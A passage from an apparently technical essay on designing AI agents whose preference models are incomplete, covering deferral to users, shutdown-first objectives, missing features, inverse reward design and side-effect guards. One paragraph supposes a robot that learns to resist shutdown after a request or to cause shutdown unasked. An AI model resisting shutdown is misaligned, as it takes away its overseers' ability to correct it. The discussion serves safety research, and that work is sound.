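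Suppose the new plan is worth 10 to her, the current arrangement is worth 8, and she picks the better one 90% of the time. A robot certain of those values gets 10 by acting and an average of 9.8 by deferring, so it acts. If it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, acting averages 6, doing nothing gives 8 and deferring averages 8.6, so it defers. More generally, when people make random errors, a robot with no doubt about their utilities never does best by deferring. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that used a single best estimate never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

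Forcing people to choose can make them look error-prone when they aren't. Suppose the traveller has no settled weight for cost, and each time she has to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona she uses a slightly different weight, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. She will choose Lisbon about 72% of the time and Barcelona about 28%. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will treat her choices of Barcelona as mistakes. If it is also certain what that function is, it will stop deferring to her.

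Unlike someone making ordinary errors, she would always choose Lisbon if it were better on both features, whatever weight she used. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the robot learn several utilities. Deferring to a rational person is then never a dominated choice. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because other actions may be undominated too.

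They also propose putting obedience to shutdown instructions above every other objective. If preferences about shutdown and preferences about tasks are independent, a sum can represent them. But eleven tasks worth 10 each would outweigh a bonus of 100 for obeying, and a larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the robot couldn't choose between them. A lexicographic ranking avoids both problems by comparing obedience first and tasks only when obedience is equal.

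This ranking gives up continuity, the condition that money-pump arguments don't support. A rule at the top then overrides everything below it, however small the risk of breaking it. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, a strict rule against killing could stop a robot from ever driving, since any journey might cause a death. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for it, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off.

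The ranking also works only if the robot records whether someone has asked it to shut down. If the training data omit this, people's consistent preference for having their instructions obeyed will look like a mixture of two conflicting preferences, and the robot will learn whichever appears more often. It might then resist shutdown after a request or cause shutdown without one.

### Consistent weights on the wrong features

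An agent with stable weights can be consistent without tracking what people value. In a talk summarised in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued that measurable stand-ins for values fail when circumstances vary widely. The ticket program's £20 an hour is a stand-in for the tiredness and lost time the traveller wants to avoid. An hour asleep on a night train is better for her than an hour standing in a corridor, but the program counts both as £20.

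Chang concludes that systems built on such stand-ins guarantee misalignment in the long term, and that machines should mostly process judgements about value instead. This conclusion is too strong for narrow tasks. If nearly all the tickets are for daytime trains with seats, duration may be a good enough guide. The conclusion is more convincing for a general assistant, because its designer can't check every situation in which it will use a stand-in.

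Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that designers should model the reasons behind preferences. Knowing that someone chose one ticket over another gives little guidance about an unfamiliar ticket unless the system also knows why. They divide a human decision into three stages:

1. Evaluate: judge the options separately by each value, such as thrift, restfulness or concern for the climate.
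2. Commensurate: combine those judgements into a ranking that suits the context, leaving options unranked where the values can't be compared.
3. Decide: choose an action using that ranking, even if it is incomplete.

The night train would score well for restfulness at the first stage, so the second stage wouldn't have to penalize every hour of travel equally. The stages also make errors easier to locate. If the program picks a bad ticket, the developer can check whether it misjudged how restful the journey would be or gave rest too little weight.

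The proposal describes how people decide and is not a finished design for an agent. Choices alone may reveal too little about someone's values for a system to learn them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply an approximate understanding of concepts such as helpfulness, within a more structured model of human thinking. Using language models this way would bring in their inconsistencies, including their sensitivity to order and wording.

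They also list several ways to represent gaps, which don't all give the same results. One is to give each option a range of utilities. With weights on cost between 0.5 and 0.7, Lisbon's utility runs from 6.0 to 6.8 and the slightly cheaper Lisbon's from 6.25 to 7.15. The ranges overlap, so a program that compared only ranges would leave the two unranked, although the cheaper one is plainly better. An ensemble ranks them correctly because each of its models assigns the cheaper Lisbon a higher utility.

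### Choosing a design

The designs differ most in how they treat the cases that a single score would settle automatically.

| Design | Consistency | Main cost | Speed | How often it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Complete and transitive if ranges and weights are fixed | Eliciting weights and checking for interactions | Fast | Never, unless the designer adds a rule |
| Pareto method | Transitive but incomplete | Little, since it needs no weights | Fast, but may leave many options | Often, and more with each added feature |
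| Ensemble | Transitive but incomplete | Building and running several models | Fast if the models run in parallel | When the models disagree |
| Chang's proposal | Improves if people's answers update the weights | People's time | As slow as the person | In every hard choice |
| Several utilities with uncertainty | Transitive but incomplete | Richer data and heavier computation | Slower | Depends on what it has learned |
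| Shutdown first, then tasks | Complete and transitive, but not continuous | Ensuring that shutdown is safe | Fast | Always obeys shutdown; on tasks, depends on the rest of the design |
| Modelling reasons | Depends on how it combines values | Learning the values themselves | Unknown | When it can't combine the values |

The rate of deferral can vary widely between methods. Suppose the differences in cost and architecture between pairs of cities are random, independent and follow the same bell curve. A Pareto method leaves half of the pairs unranked, the ensemble with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 on cost leaves about 12% unranked, and a weighted sum leaves almost none. With a third such feature, the Pareto method leaves 75% unranked.

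If the agent asked the traveller about every pair it left unranked, 1,000 comparisons would lead to about 500 questions under the Pareto method and 120 under the ensemble. Narrowing the range of weights in the ensemble would reduce the number further, but the designer would then be answering the removed questions for her. That is reasonable when the options are similar hotels, but much harder to defend when they are job candidates or patients waiting for a liver.

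For the ticket program, a fixed rate between price and duration is enough, because the traveller has one and is happy with it. An ensemble is better suited to emissions, with weights drawn from the range of prices per kilogram that she finds reasonable. The program could then buy most tickets without asking her, and consult her only when the models choose different tickets. If that happens partway through a series of swaps, it should also keep a record of the options it has turned down, to avoid the money pump against incomplete preferences. None of these designs would make the program ask about refunds, because every model in the ensemble would omit them and all the models could choose the same wrong ticket.

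## How designers can handle features the model lacks

To find a feature that all of an agent's models leave out, a designer needs evidence other than the models' scores. Much of the relevant research comes from robotics, where a person can correct a robot by pushing its arm.

### Noticing that something is missing

Suppose the ticket program picks a three-hour journey for £100, and the traveller overrules it and buys a different three-hour journey for £120. A trade-off between time and money can't explain her choice, because both journeys take three hours. A program designed as if its list of features were complete can only treat the override as a mistake or lower its estimate of how much she cares about money.

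Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave robots a third possibility. Their robot assumes that people tend to choose what scores well on their own objective:

P(choice) is proportional to e^(β × score)

The parameter β measures how consistently a person makes the highest-scoring choice, from choosing at random when β is 0 to nearly always choosing the best option when β is large. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights on its features. When no set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the estimate of β falls. The robot then lowers its confidence in its own features and learns less from what the person did.

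The two tickets score −160 and −180. The traveller has about a 12% chance of picking the lower-scoring one if β is 0.1, and a 50% chance if β is 0. One override therefore favours β = 0 over β = 0.1 by about four to one, and five independent overrides of the same kind favour it by about 1,300 to one.

A moving robot has no time for the full calculation, so it uses a shortcut. It works out the smallest push that would have changed its recorded features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

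estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have been enough, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ reflects how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants a cup closer to the table pushes straight down, which is close to the smallest push needed, so the robot's confidence is high. Someone who twists the arm to keep the cup upright may also lower the cup slightly, but a far smaller push would have lowered it by the same amount. If the robot records height but not tilt, its confidence falls and it barely changes its weights.

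Twelve people tested this on a robot arm. The robot learned as well as a standard robot, which learned from every correction, when participants corrected a feature in its model. When the feature was missing from its model, the robot ended up closer to the desired movement than the standard one, and participants reported less unwanted learning. Their ratings of how well the two robots did the task did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

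A model can also attribute a choice to a recorded feature when a missing one caused it. In another test, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths happened to avoid a laptop as well, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. The ticket program could make the same mistake if the traveller chose a refundable two-hour ticket for £130 over a non-refundable three-hour ticket for £100. Without a field for refunds, it would infer that an hour is worth at least £30 to her. To detect that a feature was missing, it would need an example of her paying extra for a refundable ticket that was no faster.

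*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses features that a robot records but people teach badly. People who care about a feature tend to keep it steady across demonstrations, so if a person's paths pass a laptop at widely varying distances, the person either doesn't care about the distance or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot compares the variation with what simulations show for attended and ignored features, names the feature it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations.

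In a study with 12 people, the learned objective improved slightly when the robot named the feature it needed demonstrations for. It got slightly worse when the request was unguided or when people were shown the robot's current behaviour. Most of the benefit seems to have come from how the robot used the new demonstrations. Once told to attend to the laptop, people were less careful about other things, so the robot used those demonstrations mainly to learn about the laptop. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself.

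### Learning the feature

Once a robot knows that its features can't explain a correction, it can ask someone to teach it a new one. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people do this with "feature traces". To teach a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person places its arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The steps are:

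1. The person gives several traces, starting from different places.
2. The robot trains a small neural network to give each state in a trace a higher value than the states after it.
3. It adds the network's output to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
4. It returns to the correction it couldn't explain and uses it to set the new weight.

A trace carries a lot of information because every pair of states in it is a comparison. The average trace in the experiments had 39 states, which gives 741 comparisons. A demonstration of the whole task, by contrast, has to show both what matters and how much it matters.

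In tests on three tasks, robots taught this way learned objectives closer to the true one than robots that learned from full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people then taught features in a simulator, and their features were not significantly worse than an expert's. But all of them had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. The traveller could easily rank cancellation terms from a full refund to none. She might struggle to rank comfort, and she couldn't teach the program about missed connections if she had never thought of them.

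A language model can suggest features that the person hasn't put into words. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o a person's demonstration alongside the best path under the robot's current objective, and asked which feature explained the difference. GPT-4o then wrote code to measure that feature. The robot relearned the weights in its objective, compared its new path with the demonstration, and repeated the process if they still differed.

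When the robot had to avoid a laptop on the way to a new destination, this method scored 0.90, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. Asking the language model for all relevant features at once scored 0.53, and asking it for the weights too scored 0.63. Without a demonstration to explain, the model tended to list features that didn't matter. When the robot had to keep away from a person, this method scored 0.66, compared with 0.54 for asking for features alone and 0.67 for asking for features and weights. Peng and colleagues also used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough. A designer who had those wouldn't need the method, so in practice a person would have to judge when to stop.

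Results since 2025 are mixed. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which details of a situation matter for an instruction, and a reward model that uses these marks matches or beats one that only reads the instruction. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) tested features that a language model proposed for software agents, and they clearly helped in only one environment. However, those features described the agents' tasks rather than anyone's preferences. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more direct method. People label the reason for each preference, and the reward model learns to predict both. For example, a traveller who overrules the program could tick "refundable" as the reason, which would leave the program much less to infer, but only if "refundable" was one of the options.

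### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A designer writes an objective with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She never considers lava, so when the robot later encounters some, her objective is not a reliable guide to what it should do. If the robot follows the objective literally, it may drive into the lava.

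Their remedy is to treat her objective as evidence of what she wants. Many other objectives, including ones with a heavy penalty for lava, would have produced the same good behaviour on the terrain she had in mind. The robot considers a range of possible true objectives and asks how likely Alice would have been to write what she wrote under each:

P(stated objective | true objective) is proportional to e^(β × V)

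V is the true value of the behaviour that the designer's stated objective produces in the situation she designed it for, and β now measures how well she writes objectives. That situation had no lava, so V does not depend on how much she values lava, and the robot stays uncertain about lava's value. It then chooses the path with the highest worst-case value across the plausible objectives, so it goes round the lava.

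Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps of dirt and grass, with lava covering 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot avoided lava far more often than the literal one. It also did so in a harder version, where the robots had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw sensor readings whose pattern differed between terrains. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

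Suppose the ticket program's developer tested the formula only on non-refundable tickets. The purchases would have been the same whatever value the formula gave to refundability, so the missing term is not evidence that the traveller places no value on refunds. The program might consider every value for refundability from £0 to £40.

When a program plans for the worst case, its choice can depend on how the developer describes the missing feature. For example, a program might choose between two three-hour tickets, a non-refundable one for £100 and a refundable one for £101. If it counts a refund as a gain of uncertain size, the worst case for the refundable ticket is a gain of nothing, so it buys the £100 ticket. If it counts the lack of a refund as a loss, the worst case for the £100 ticket is a loss of £40, so it buys the refundable one. The facts are the same either way, so this violates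 frame invariance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several reference points. The average features of the training situation worked best in their tests, but they note that a cautious robot that avoids lava would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". In the ticket example, that average is "non-refundable", so the program would avoid refunds because they were unfamiliar.

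The method also fails if none of the objectives the robot considers is close to the true one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes design easier by letting the designer write a separate objective for each environment, then treating them all as evidence about one true objective. A developer could write one formula for business trips and another for holidays without having to find one that suits both.

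Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to do better by asking about their uncertainty than by merely avoiding it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot ask about its uncertainty in objectives learned from demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about features people taught well, discards what it inferred about those they taught badly, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have almost no weight. It then asks people which of two movements they prefer, choosing the pairs whose answers should be most informative.

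In simulations, this robot did 13% better after five questions than one that used the demonstrations uncorrected. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as badly taught, it discarded good information and had a worse starting point. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point helped, and so did an explanation of what to focus on, but the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis of which features were badly taught.

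The drawback of the explanations was that people who attend to one feature reveal nothing about how it compares with the others. In simulations with one badly taught feature, the learned objective therefore improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Asking the traveller whether she likes refunds has the same fault, so the program needs to ask whether she would pay £15 for one.

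### Limiting the harm

Optimising an incomplete score can eventually drive the omitted features to their worst levels, so a designer can also restrict what an agent may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018 that an agent should change only the features of its surroundings that its user has explicitly allowed it to change. The agent can ask the user about a few of the others. It chooses these questions by minimax regret, which means minimising the largest possible loss from the restrictions that remain.

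Suppose a travel program could save £30 by moving the traveller's hotel booking or £12 by spending her loyalty points, but not both, and may ask her one question. It should ask about the hotel, because if she says no, the most it can miss is £12. If it asked about the points and she said no, it might miss a £30 saving that she would have allowed. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also uses this largest possible loss to decide when to stop asking. If the traveller thinks £12 is too little to bother with, one question is enough. In the paper's experiments, policies chosen by minimax regret, which makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be, came much closer to the best outcome than policies that only guarded against the worst one.

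A penalty for side effects doesn't require permission for each feature. The designer subtracts a charge for everything an action changes, compared with doing nothing:

score = task score − c × number of changes

Suppose a program compares the terms of two tickets line by line and charges £5 for each difference. It would refuse the earlier trader's offer of £1 off to exchange a refundable ticket for a non-refundable one, even with no estimate of what a refund is worth. But it would accept £10 off, leaving the traveller £30 worse off, and it would refuse a free upgrade to a refundable ticket because that changes the terms too. A higher charge would prevent more bad exchanges, but also more good ones.

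Developers now restrict the tools that language-model agents use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several such guards. Progent, from 2025, gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, from 2026, blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. These guards work even if nobody has written down the user's preferences. However, a guard against irreversible purchases needs information about whether a ticket is refundable, which the ticket program lacks. Without that information, the guard has to treat every purchase as irreversible and ask the traveller to confirm each one.

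*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) argues that small agents still need step limits and confirmation of side effects. It reports ways to stop such agents from repeating failed actions, but an agent that keeps trying new actions may do more damage than one that gets stuck.

### Working out whether to ask

People soon tire of confirming everything, so a designer needs to know when a question is worth the traveller's time. Suppose the ticket program now records refundability and treats it as equally likely that she values it at £40 or at nothing. It is choosing between a refundable and a non-refundable ticket that are otherwise identical. Without asking her, the program buys whichever is better on average, whereas asking lets it buy the refundable ticket only when she wants it.

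| Extra price of the refundable ticket | Best choice without asking | Average gain without asking | Average gain after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | Refundable | £19 | £19.50 | £0.50 |
| £15 | Refundable | £5 | £12.50 | £7.50 |
| £20 | Either | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| £30 | Non-refundable | £0 | £5 | £5 |

The gains are relative to buying the non-refundable ticket. When the refundable ticket costs £1 extra, buying it without asking is almost as good as asking, because the only possible mistake is an even chance of wasting £1. At £15 extra, the same mistake wastes £15. The value of asking peaks at £20, where neither ticket is a better guess, and then falls because she gains less from the refundable ticket at higher prices, even if she wants it.

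If she would pay £2 to avoid the time and annoyance of answering, the program should ask when the extra price is between £4 and £36. One answer can also apply to many purchases. Over ten trips where the extra price is £1, asking once is worth £5 in total, provided she values refunds equally on every trip.

The calculation depends on the program's probabilities. If it were 90% sure that she values refunds at £40, asking would be worth only £1.50 when the price difference is £15, so an overconfident program would ask too rarely. The original program, which doesn't record refundability, would calculate that asking is worth nothing.

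### Keeping choices consistent when the model changes

Adding a feature changes the program's ranking. Before the change, the program prefers a non-refundable ticket for £100 to a refundable one for £120, and afterwards it prefers the refundable one. This reversal needn't be incoherent under the theory of growing models, but an auditor can't tell it from a contradiction without knowing when the model changed. The developer should therefore record the version of the model that made each choice, including the feature list, the weights and any answers from the traveller that the program used.

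A change partway through a task can cause waste. Suppose the program compares three-hour tickets two at a time and keeps the winner each time.

| Ticket | Price | Refundable | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | No | −160 | −160 |
| B | £120 | Yes | −180 | −140 |
| C | £130 | Yes | −190 | −150 |

The program compares ticket A with ticket B and discards B. The developer then adds refundability to the model, and the program compares A with C and buys C. The traveller pays £10 more for C than she would have for B, which is just as good. The program would have bought A using only the old model and B using only the new one, so it buys C only because the model changed between comparisons. The program should use the same features throughout a task. If a new feature is too important to leave until the next task, the program should restart the comparisons,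 including every ticket.

The developer also needs a rule for reopening old choices, and a sensible one is to reopen a choice when the gain under the new model exceeds the cost of reversing it now. If the program bought ticket A last week, switching to B would cost the £20 difference in price plus any exchange fee. B's refundability is worth £40 to the traveller, so the switch is worthwhile if the fee is less than £20. Without such a rule, the program might pay a £25 fee to correct a £20 mistake, or keep a bad ticket that it could exchange without a fee.

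When designers add a feature, they may need to revise what the program learned from past choices as well as revisit old purchases. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues give a new feature an initial weight of zero, a good starting point because it leaves every existing ranking unchanged until there is evidence for a different weight. Their robot then uses only the correction it couldn't explain, and adjusts only the new feature's weight. That isn't enough for a program that wrongly inferred from a traveller's choice that an hour was worth £30, because the program had counted that choice as explained. Once it records refunds, it should estimate every weight again from all her past choices, which might return the value of an hour to £20.

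### When nothing signals the gap

All four methods need some signal that a feature is missing. The cheap journey with two separate bookings is a hard case because nobody has thought about the risk of a missed connection. The traveller has no reason to overrule the program, so its confidence in its features stays high, and she can't teach it a feature she hasn't noticed. A language model's training data may well cover missed connections, but someone has to prompt the model. A method that looks for differences between her choices and the program's would find none.

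Inverse reward design could help before anything went wrong, but only if the program can detect that the journey has two bookings and that each of the developer's test journeys had one. If the website shows a single price and arrival time, the journey looks like any other. A guard that asked the traveller to confirm the purchase would let her object, but she would probably approve it.

The first clear sign that an agent's model lacks a feature may be a bad outcome, such as a missed train. A developer can at least make sure that such signs reach the agent by collecting complaints, cancellations and unexpected costs alongside its purchase records, and by having someone check whether the recorded features explain them.
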